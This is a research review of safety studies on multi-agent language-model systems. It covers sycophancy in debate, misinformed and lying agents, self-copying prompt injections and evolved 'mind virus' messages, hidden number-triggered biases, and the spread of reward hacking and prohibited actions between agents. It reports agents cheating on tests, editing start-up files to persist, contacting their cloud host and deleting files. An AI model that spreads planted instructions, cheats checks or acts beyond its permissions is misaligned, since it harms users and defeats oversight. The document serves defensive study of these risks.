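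| Llama-3.1-8B, hard exams | 21.4% | 15.8% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard exams | 14.8% | 17.7% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

If q is the accuracy of a single answer, the switching condition correctly predicts whether debate did better or worse than that answer in all six rows, though three of the differences are small enough to be chance. But beating a single answer is weak evidence that discussion helps, because agents that revised alone beat debating agents in every row. Their lead was clear for Qwen's exams and both Ministral rows, but could be chance for Llama. Many of the corrections made in debate would probably have happened without discussion.

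Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the responses of nine others. Letting one agent write ten times as much worked about as well as a full debate or better, and used a fraction of the total tokens.

Ministral's accuracy on maths fell from 48% to 31% when it read irrelevant reasoning from its peers, and to 21% when it read relevant reasoning. Irrelevant text was therefore enough to produce more than half of the loss. The Ministral agents also agreed with each other less in debate than when they worked alone (42% against 55%), so reading their peers' text seems to have confused them more than it made them conform.

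The other two models did converge. Qwen agents in the exam debates gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but their measure also counts agents that follow a correct majority. In debate, Qwen agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones, so following the majority was sometimes useful.

This setup made it hard for debate to help. The agents were small models with no assigned roles, and each saw at most about 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the argument that would have changed its answer. The results are weak evidence about larger models that can read full arguments, but they show that a study of debate needs a comparison group whose agents revise their answers alone.

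### Making agents more or less agreeable

Sycophancy means agreeing with a view because someone else holds it, rather than because of the evidence. Researchers first studied it in conversations between models and users, and training on human approval may encourage it. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for eight levels of sycophancy, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. They tested every pairing of levels in two-agent debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

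Groups of very agreeable agents generally did worst. When two Qwen agents debated common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% and was lowest when both were peacemakers. For pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. The largest gap on any task was 5.9 points. In several other settings the best pair combined a more agreeable agent with a more stubborn one, perhaps because one agent has to be willing to accept a correction. The best and worst of several dozen combinations would differ somewhat by chance, so these ranges probably overstate the effect.

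In some designs, a judge reads the debate and chooses the answer. The judge's level of sycophancy made little difference to its accuracy, which stayed around 86% to 87% on common-sense questions.

Yao and colleagues also studied cases in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one of them was right. In two-agent debates on common-sense questions, 80% to 86% of these cases failed to end with both agents giving the right answer. With a judge, 36% to 41% ended in a wrong decision. The two results are not quite comparable, because a judge has to choose, while two agents can still disagree at the end. The first result counts those disagreements as failures, so it doesn't show how often the agents settled on a wrong answer together.

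The paper's most striking result is a correlation of 0.90 between how sycophantic agents were and how often they abandoned right answers. But GPT-5-mini assigned the sycophancy scores, and it was told to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer to join a peer will tend to score highly on both measures, so some of the correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored. The experiment with different prompts is better evidence that agreeableness causes errors, and it found effects of a few points.

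Agents can also express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, an agent chose the same option at the end of the debate as at the beginning. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether debate made the agents more accurate. But it does show that polite or hostile wording in a transcript is poor evidence of who has changed position.

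### Sycophancy or reasonable deference?

An agent can give up a right answer for good reasons. Suppose a question has two options, and three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. One of them finds that both of the others disagree with it. The chance that it alone is right is

(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The agent should switch, even though it will give up the right answer in three out of ten such cases. An observer who looked only at those three cases could not distinguish it from a sycophantic agent caving in to the majority.

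Deferring to other agents can become a mistake when their answers are not independent, and each round of discussion makes them less independent. An agent that gives the majority the same weight in round three as in round one will be too easily convinced.

Studies that count right-to-wrong switches can't distinguish between the two explanations. The failed payoff fits deference a little better, as does Zhao and colleagues' finding that an argument's content affects agents even when its answer has been removed. The troublemaker and peacemaker experiment shows that sycophancy lowers accuracy when a prompt asks for it, but it doesn't measure how sycophantic an ordinary agent is.

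A test could distinguish reasonable agents from sycophantic ones by showing an agent the same majority twice, once as the result of five separate investigations and once as five copies of a single investigation. A reasonable agent would trust the separate investigations more, while a sycophantic agent would treat both majorities the same.

Persuasive wording is another possible cause. In the misinformation tests described below, however, the style of a false passage made little difference to a single agent. Clickbait, propaganda and six other styles changed the odds of an error by no more than about a third compared with a plain false statement. Style may matter more in a debate, where an opponent can adapt its argument.

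### One misinformed member

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of agents in which none intends to deceive. Three agents debated a question after one, two or all three had read a short passage containing a relevant falsehood. The agents didn't know the passage might be false. The questions covered moral judgments, common-sense puzzles about sentences, and facts that take several steps to work out. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

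When one agent in three is misinformed, the group may answer well without any help from discussion, because the two uninformed agents can outvote the misinformed one. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers, with the same number coming from agents that had read the false passage.

When one member was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On moral judgments, debates that ended in a vote scored 7 to 12 points lower than a vote alone for all three models. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded a colleague during the debate, but it would have lost a vote held without one.

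With two or three misinformed members, the result usually reversed. Debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS, with smaller and less consistent gains for Llama. When most members are misinformed, a vote tends to repeat their mistake, while discussion gives the group another chance to reach the right answer. Even after debate, though, a group in which everyone was misinformed did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that had read nothing.

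The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with its colleagues more often, and each disagreement was a chance for an agent to switch answers. It differed from a given colleague in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. It was not unusually persuasive, since uninformed agents who disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted each other's answers when they disagreed.

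The misinformed agent's position in the speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. In one version of the debate, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer, so a misinformed agent speaking last could decide the outcome alone.

True information often spread better than false information. On the sentence puzzles, when only one of the three agents had read a true and helpful passage, the group got 48% to 81% of the benefit it got when all three had read it. One misinformed agent did 25% to 28% of the damage that three did. On factual questions the difference was smaller, and for GLM there was none. This is further evidence that agents do more than count how many others support each answer.

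These debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the puzzles and moral questions, those passages did three to seven times as much harm as passages the judges had not confirmed, so ordinary mistakes in a retrieved document would probably do less harm.

### One lying member

A liar has several advantages over an honest agent with bad information. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the misinformed agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in only 30% to 64% of debates, because it often didn't believe the passage or drew a different conclusion from it. A liar can give the wrong answer every time, so all else being equal, it would have about 1.6 to 3.3 times as many chances to mislead the group. It can also refuse to concede, invent evidence and wait until the end to speak.

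But lying may make an agent less convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe, an advantage that an honest agent with a false belief has over a liar.

Wynn and colleagues summarise an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) that tested deliberate falsehood directly. One agent gave a true answer calmly, and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer, with high confidence. The debate lasted one round, so the truthful agent had no chance to reply. The result suggests that wording can matter a great deal when a judge compares two speakers, even if it matters little in a passage that an agent reads alone.

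*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers a related case, in which two agents debated whether another model's answer contained a mistake. Each had to persuade a judge of its assigned side, so one always argued for something false. The debaters made up evidence, misread the task's requirements and overstated their claims. For four of the six model pairs, the debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger agent working alone, on a 100-point measure that mainly rewards finding mistakes.

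Chen, Niu and colleagues explain this with game theory. If debaters care only about winning, their messages may carry no information about the truth. A perfect judge would then ignore them, but real judges don't, so the debate can leave them worse off than if they had heard nothing. Competitive debate can still be useful if the debaters know something the judge doesn't. According to Qian's summary, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that it helped on questions about an article that only the debaters could read.

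The results of Becker and colleagues imply that one misinformed agent in three lowered the group's accuracy on the sentence puzzles by 4 to 13 points. That is a smaller loss than in most of the competitive debates, but those debates used different tasks and scores. They also had two speakers and a judge, so the side arguing for a falsehood did half of the talking. A liar probably does more harm than an honest agent with the same false belief, because it has many more chances to mislead the group, but these experiments can't show how much more harm it does.

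### When discussion beats a vote

Zhao and colleagues work out the gain from debate by sorting questions according to the first answers. On some questions the vote is already right. On others the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and on the rest nobody has it. Then

gain = (share where the vote misses a right answer × recovery rate) + (share where nobody is right × discovery rate) − (share where the vote is right × damage rate).

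Suppose agents vote on the answers to 100 questions. The vote is right on 70. On another 15, at least one agent gives the right answer but the vote doesn't select it, and on the remaining 15 no agent gives the right answer. If debate corrects 40% of the first group of errors and 10% of the second, but makes 5% of the right answers wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 questions. If it makes 11% of the right answers wrong, the gain disappears. Debate is therefore most promising when agents disagree and one of them can show why it is right.

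Across eight sets of questions, an ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% accuracy with Qwen3-4B and 60.1% with OLMo3-7B. A vote among 20 separate answers, which used a similar amount of computing, averaged 71.6% and 58.2%. Debate's advantage with Qwen3-4B depends mostly on one set of 60 questions on morality, which contributed about 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gain in accuracy came from discussion or only from the final step, in which a model could overrule the vote. Applying that step to the first answers raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%. Applying it after two rounds of discussion gave 78.3%, and after three rounds 78.5%. The discussion rounds therefore added about two points, but this comparison doesn't show how much of that the agents would have gained by revising their answers without discussion.

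The instructions given to debaters can also affect whether they reach the right answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested a collaborative format in which two agents add missing evidence, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, while software checks that their quotations match the source exactly. This format was the only one that, on average, beat the stronger agent working alone. A format that encouraged consensus performed close to the average of its two agents, because the stronger agent would abandon a correct judgment to agree with the weaker agent.

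A debate can lose right answers even when it improves the group's vote. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, four Qwen agents with slightly different weights discussed 300 exam questions for five rounds. The accuracy of a vote on their answers rose from 72% to 76%. But at least one agent had the right answer on 84% of the questions at the start, and on only 76% by the end. A system can go back to the lost answers only if it has kept the first round.

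## Can a planted instruction or goal copy itself from agent to agent?

A planted instruction that gets each reader to pass it on can reach further than a liar in a debate, which can mislead only the agents that read its messages. Suppose a company splits its hiring among three agents. The first reads CVs, the second ranks the candidates and the third sends job offers. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV can reach only the first agent directly. But if that agent copies the instruction into its summary, the second agent reads it too and may copy it into the ranking. The instruction can then reach the third agent, which never opens a CV but can send an offer.

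Self-copying therefore weakens the common precaution of letting only a few agents read outside material and giving the important permissions to others. Self-copying gives an attacker little extra if they can already reach the target. For example, when all the agents share one machine, controlling the first agent may be enough.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, sort such attacks by how they spread. In some systems, the software copies the text by automatically storing whatever arrives. In others, an agent reads a message, accepts it and passes it on. A bias can also pass between agents through text that never mentions it. An agent can refuse to pass on a message it finds suspicious, but this doesn't help if the software has already copied it.

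### When the software makes the copies

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Agent Smith*, using agents that could read both text and images. Each agent had an album of up to ten recent images. In every round, the experimenters paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked the other about an image from its own album. The software then added that image to the other agent's album.

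Gu and colleagues altered one image so that an agent searching its image album would nearly always select it and then write a chosen harmful sentence. They put the image into the album of one agent out of 256. After 24 rounds, more than 99% of the agents had written the sentence at least once. An attacker compromising one agent per round would have reached only 24 agents in that time. The researchers also tried a written message urging agents to spread harmful content, but it infected none of them.

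In their largest simulation, with a million agents, the harmful behaviour reached nearly all of them within 27 to 31 rounds, but they started that run with copies of the image in 1,024 albums to save computing. By their growth formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 more rounds.

The album's size affected the result because the software discarded the oldest image when an album was full. In round 16, 78% to 90% of agents were writing the harmful sentence when albums had room for ten images, compared with 44% to 56% when they had room for two. In some runs, a less heavily altered image still spread quickly, but many agents that carried it didn't write the exact sentence.

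Email gives attackers a more realistic route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment called Morris-II, in which assistants stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when drafting new emails. A poisoned message could therefore enter the model's context during a later draft. It contained instructions to reproduce the message and add private information. The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. Over 20 handovers, the rate at which the message both copied itself and caused harm stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the experiment took place in a closed test system.

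Morris-II relied on both the software, which retrieved the message, and the model, which wrote it into the new email. Lee and Tiwari's (2024) Prompt Infection attack relied more heavily on the model. An agent that reads the planted text follows it as a command and repeats it in its own message to the next agent. The agent only has to mistake the text for a legitimate instruction, not find it convincing.

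Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying prompts with prompts that didn't copy themselves, in systems where agents saw the whole conversation and in systems where they saw only part of it. They found that agents were vulnerable even when they didn't share all their messages. They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. As a defence, they proposed labelling messages that come from other agents.

Later attacks make more use of persistent memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies planted text that stays in one assistant's memory, gets into a document the assistant produces, and infects another person's assistant when the document is shared. The two assistants do not need to exchange messages.

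### When agents pass on a goal themselves

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what happens when one agent tries to persuade others in ordinary conversation. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to spread it further. Their first test used a team of six coding agents, which took jobs from a shared list, worked on the same files and could send one another private messages. Each of the five ordinary agents also had its own memory file.

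The sixth agent's system prompt gave it a cause to spread, and the agent could only send messages. Two of the four causes were fairly harmless: the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the dominance of AI over humans. To find effective prompts, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidates over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

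At the end of each run, the agents learned that their context was about to be erased and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a score of 3, for clear advocacy of the cause, counted as infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose this measure because judging the conversations or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisy results. The measure also excludes agents that were only polite about the cause in a message.

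The measure can still err in both directions. DeepSeek V3.2 counted as uninfected with AI welfare because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability. The AI welfare prompt also had agents ask one another to name a right that AI systems are owed, and the judge gave a 3 to memory files containing proposals for specific rights. An agent could therefore score as infected partly because it recorded its answer to another agent's question.

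The harmless causes spread in nearly all the models tested. AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers had tuned the harmful prompts only on Gemini, which may explain some of this difference, but all their attempts to tune harmful prompts on Haiku had failed.

The infected teams also acted on the planted goals. Haiku agents that took up the whale cause wrote code for translating whale calls. Gemini agents that took up AI dominance abandoned their jobs, wrote manifestos and edited start-up files so that the message would reappear. In one trial out of 20, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its test environment. Agents also often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, even when neither agent in the conversation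 was the original carrier.

Most of the spread depended on the original carrier, which could message all five teammates repeatedly. In a second layout, it could message only one teammate, which would then have to persuade the others. Infection rates were much lower because the message usually failed at that second step, so an agent that has been persuaded isn't necessarily good at persuading others.

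### A message that keeps spreading but loses its meaning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested longer spread with what they call a virus chain. Two agents, each on its own computer, meet and can exchange messages over ten turns. The software then erases their contexts, leaving only their files, and each newly infected agent meets agents that haven't seen the message. One of the files holds the agent's standing instructions, which the agent can edit and the software inserts into its system prompt every time it starts. OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, uses the same arrangement.

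A judge counted a new agent as infected if its files now contained the message and would probably lead the agent to spread it at its next meeting. Only infected agents continued to the next hop, so the infection rate at hop ten is the chance that a surviving copy infects one more agent, not the chance that a message survives all ten hops.

The prompts from the coding team did poorly here. AI dominance and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and the whale message rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three, AI welfare, Chinese dominance and US dominance, survived ten hops. But when the researchers asked infected agents questions that should have revealed the ideology, such as how to shut down a group of old AI agents, the answers contained little of it.

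The researchers then evolved new messages in the chain itself. Some kept their ideology over ten hops, while others continued to infect agents at the same rate as their ideology faded. For example, a message about American dominance became one about agents' dependence on their processors and operating system. A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as if it mattered.

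This drift had two causes. Agents merged the message with their existing instructions, which told them to be helpful and resourceful, and each agent retold it in its own words, often making it more acceptable to the next agent. The test did not penalise these changes, because an agent counted as infected if it was likely to pass something on, even if that no longer resembled the original.

Drift makes an attack harder to control, but also harder to track. Coverage falls towards zero if a monitor counts agents that support American dominance, but may not fall at all if it counts agents that are trying to recruit others.

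Many of the evolved messages that avoided drift included a request to copy the text exactly. This also worked for messages that asked agents to do something rather than believe something. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four actions: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly changing a programming tool, deleting a user's files and running an unknown installation script. After a small drop at the second hop, infection rates stayed roughly constant. Where an agent stored the message made a large difference.

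| Where the agent carried the message | Infected the next agent | Failed because the carrier didn't spread it | Failed because the other agent didn't accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Some other file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that had saved the message in an ordinary file often didn't mention it at its next meeting. If we leave out the failures caused by the carrier, the infection rate was 71% for messages in the standing instructions and 55% for those in other files. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from carriers that didn't try to pass the message on, or didn't try properly. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should make this kind of spread much harder, but it would also prevent legitimate updates.

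Agents didn't always copy the messages exactly. In runs of 20 hops, they added endorsements from earlier carriers or softened orders into suggestions. When the researchers compared the surviving versions of two of the messages with the originals, some of the altered versions infected more agents. Nobody had designed these improvements, which persisted because only messages that infected an agent went on to the next hop.

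Many of the evolved messages also shared an odd style, full of talk about consciousness, persistence and "resonance". This style was about as common in the model's first drafts, before any selection, so most of it came from the model rather than from selection. Removing it usually made the harmful ideologies spread less well, but some messages spread well without it. A filter for this vocabulary would catch many of these messages and miss others.

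### Which agents resist, and what a warning does

More capable models were not always more resistant to the action messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the message into its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent can evidently reject an extreme ideology and still accept a harmful action if the message presents it as routine maintenance.

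Agents with blank instructions and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Giving agents a task reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents worked on the task instead of passing the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when the system described the conversation as part of a social network. A defined personality didn't protect them. For example, an agent playing a pirate accepted the message in pirate language.

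The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the standing instructions, telling agents that self-spreading ideas existed and that they should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, none of the four action messages spread. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its instructions.

The researchers also evolved new messages to get past the warning. They ran 15 generations against Haiku, and none of the more than 150 messages got beyond the first hop. They argue that the defender has an advantage because every message they managed to evolve has to include an open request to be copied, which is exactly what the warning describes. The test covered only one model and one way of generating messages, so it doesn't rule out an attack that first gets the agent to ignore its instructions. Taken literally, the warning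 would also apply to a manager's request to adopt a new coding rule and tell the rest of the team.

Spread was also harder in a busier environment. The researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to evolve posts that would spread there. Some posts infected their first reader, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. The exception was an installation script that overwrote the reader's standing instructions when the reader ran it. With Gemini 3 Flash, it spread one hop about 60% of the time. It worked because the script made the copy, so the agent only had to be persuaded to run it. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at this kind of spread but no clear success.

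Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. An effective message is hard to develop and may fail on another model. Training models to refuse harmful requests also helps protect them against these messages. Attackers often have easier options, such as flooding a social network with automated posts. The researchers expect the risk to grow if companies deploy many specialised agents, some of which outsiders can reach only through several others. Removing an infection could also become difficult, because any agent missed in the clean-up could reinfect the rest.

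This verdict seems right for the messages they tested, but the experiments may have missed more effective ones. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), Anderson agrees that the risk currently looks easy to reduce, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among agents in practice. A message that an optimiser produces in a few generations could be less persuasive than one that arises from the agents' own work, and is probably easier to recognise.

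### A bias that no message mentions

A warning against suspicious requests is less useful if the text looks harmless. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that text can change a model's preferences about an unrelated subject. For example, telling one model to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Researchers don't fully understand why such links exist.

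Weckbecker and colleagues tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and selected the ten that most increased its preference for a given animal. They then connected six agents in a chain. The first had a system prompt telling it to favour one of the numbers and a request to share that preference. The others had ordinary system prompts and received only messages. Afterwards the researchers gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations, under 1%, in which the target animal appeared.

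Talking about any number can change an agent's answers, so the experiment was repeated with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after discussing the selected numbers than after discussing random ones, averaged over the ten numbers.

| Animal | 1st agent | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
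| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The effect faded along the chain but often didn't disappear. At the third agent, a clear difference remained for nearly all of the ten animals tested, and at the sixth it remained for three. Results were similar in a two-way chain, where messages travelled to the last agent and back to the first.

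These multiples can make the effect sound larger than it was. The strongest number made the first agent name the lion 1,386 times as often as before any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the original rate must have been below 0.08%. The same number raised the sixth agent's rate to 9.4 times the original, which is still fewer than 1% of its answers.

The researchers also tested for an effect on truthfulness, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a chain of three agents. They compared numbers that had made a single agent more truthful with numbers that had made it less so. The third agent averaged 74.2% correct after conversations about the first kind and 73.8% after the second, a statistically clear but tiny difference. Without any conversation, the model got 78.7% right, so talking about a number at all lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number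 did. This part of the study didn't include random numbers for comparison, so it is unclear whether one kind of number lowered truthfulness or the other raised it.

Even a weak effect of this kind creates a problem for content filters, which normally look for a forbidden topic or a harmful instruction. These messages contain only enthusiasm for a number, and rewording them doesn't help much because a paraphrase would keep the number. A monitor might notice that coding agents had started praising 613, but it couldn't tell from the message that the result would be a preference for lions. Anderson therefore considers this route much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion.

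The attack has practical limits. Each link between a number and a preference is specific to one model, so a different model could repeat the number without picking up the bias. The experiments used simple conversations between small models, and the researchers controlled the first agent's system prompt, which an outsider usually can't do. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that a planted message could start the process instead, since the later agents picked up the bias from messages alone, but they didn't test this.

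## Do agents pick up misconduct from colleagues without an attacker?

Someone wrote the seed on purpose in each of the attacks above, but an improper shortcut can also start without an attacker. Suppose the shopkeeper's coder can't get an automatic test to pass, so it writes the total that the test expects directly into the program. This is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. Another coder that opens the project to see how its colleague passed the test may then do the same.

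Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish between inventing an improper strategy and adopting one that the context presents as established work. An agent that would almost never invent such a strategy may still adopt one. If so, a test that starts each agent with a clean context measures only how often agents initiate misconduct, and can make a team look safer than it is.

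Agents can independently make the same mistakes or misbehave in similar ways, especially if they are copies of one model. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave a branch of their project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". To show that cheating spreads, a study therefore has to compare agents that saw cheating with similar agents that did not.

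### Taking over work that has already gone wrong

Reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through unauthorised message boards prompted Wu and colleagues to build RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 simulated workplace scenarios. In each one, an agent can finish a task safely or take a specific prohibited action. The researchers compared three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, it received an explicit request for the prohibited action. In the handoff condition, the agent's history already contained that request, followed by the work of an agent that had inspected the system and was about to carry the action out. The only new message was "Continue". A Qwen model with weakened refusals had written these histories. The software counted harm only if the tested agent then took the action itself.

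| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The last two columns involve the same harmful aim, so the difference between them comes from how the agent encountered it. The unsafe history added 30 to 45 percentage points for three of the four models, but for Qwen the difference could easily be due to chance.

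Agents took prohibited actions much less often when given shorter histories. DeepSeek took none in 60 runs with part of the history removed, although it never completed the task safely. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in six of 60 such runs, and in all six the shortened history ended with a complete command rather than in the middle of a thought. A fully written action may therefore influence the next agent more than a long stretch of bad reasoning.

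These results suggest that agents adopt misconduct more readily than they originate it, but they provide little evidence about how often outbreaks occur naturally. Each model faced each scenario only once per condition, and a true harm rate of up to about 14% could plausibly produce no harm in 20 runs. The unsafe histories were synthetic and were presented as the agent's own past, which may influence it more than a message from a colleague would. No agent passed the strategy on to a third agent. The 40% to 95% figures therefore describe what happens after one strong exposure, and the chance of such an exposure is unknown.

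Wu and colleagues separately checked whether supposedly isolated agents could communicate. Using the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they sent text between two test environments. The researchers made the connection themselves, so the check shows that a path exists but not that agents would find it.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told agents to maximise a fund's profits while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but several drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the study's tests. Some of this was inertia, since agents in a related test put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

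### A cheat in the team's record

The most direct evidence about colleagues comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with designs and predictions fixed in advance and 20,111 agent submissions. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, but allowed them to write "ABORT" and explain why the task was impossible.

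In most of the experiments, an agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test and if a language model that wasn't told the experimental condition confirmed that the code broke the rules. All the models were ordinary released versions, and about 80% of the submissions came from one, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for that model unless stated otherwise.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates submitted in the previous round. Each submission was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

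That comparison might exaggerate the effect of exposure, because an agent with a tempting problem is more likely to have cheating teammates and also more likely to cheat by itself. Later experiments avoided this by planting a record and changing one feature at a time. A single accepted cheat still raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Agents also cheated without seeing an example, as 33% of the team agents did in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

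Agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next. On a second problem whose record was empty, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if the first record had been empty. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the first agent's context, not its notes.

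To see whether cheating could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the submissions were unlabelled. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

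Copying doesn't explain all of this growth. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents, so it can't account for most of the 11% in the first round. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. This suggests that agents can also learn from honest colleagues' failures that an honest solution won't pass. A planted cheat doesn't spread on every problem, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem contained one.

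### Permission or a working method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an "accepted" label as permission, because it shows that the system tolerates the cheat. They may also learn a method from the record, because every honest solution fails and the cheat is working code that passes. Four results from three of the experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

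| | Nothing about acceptance | Agent learns that passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 6% cheated | 44% cheated |
| One or more cheats in view | 64% cheated | 96% cheated |

The cells come from different experiments on the same model, so small differences between them mean little. But the large differences suggest that neither explanation is enough alone, because news about acceptance increased cheating when agents had no example to copy, and an example increased it when they had no sign of approval.

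Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labelled "accepted" than the same cheat labelled "rejected" or left unlabelled. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Yet most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", which is hard to explain if they copied cheats because they thought cheating was allowed. The agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the rejected code passed, so they may have believed the test result over the label.

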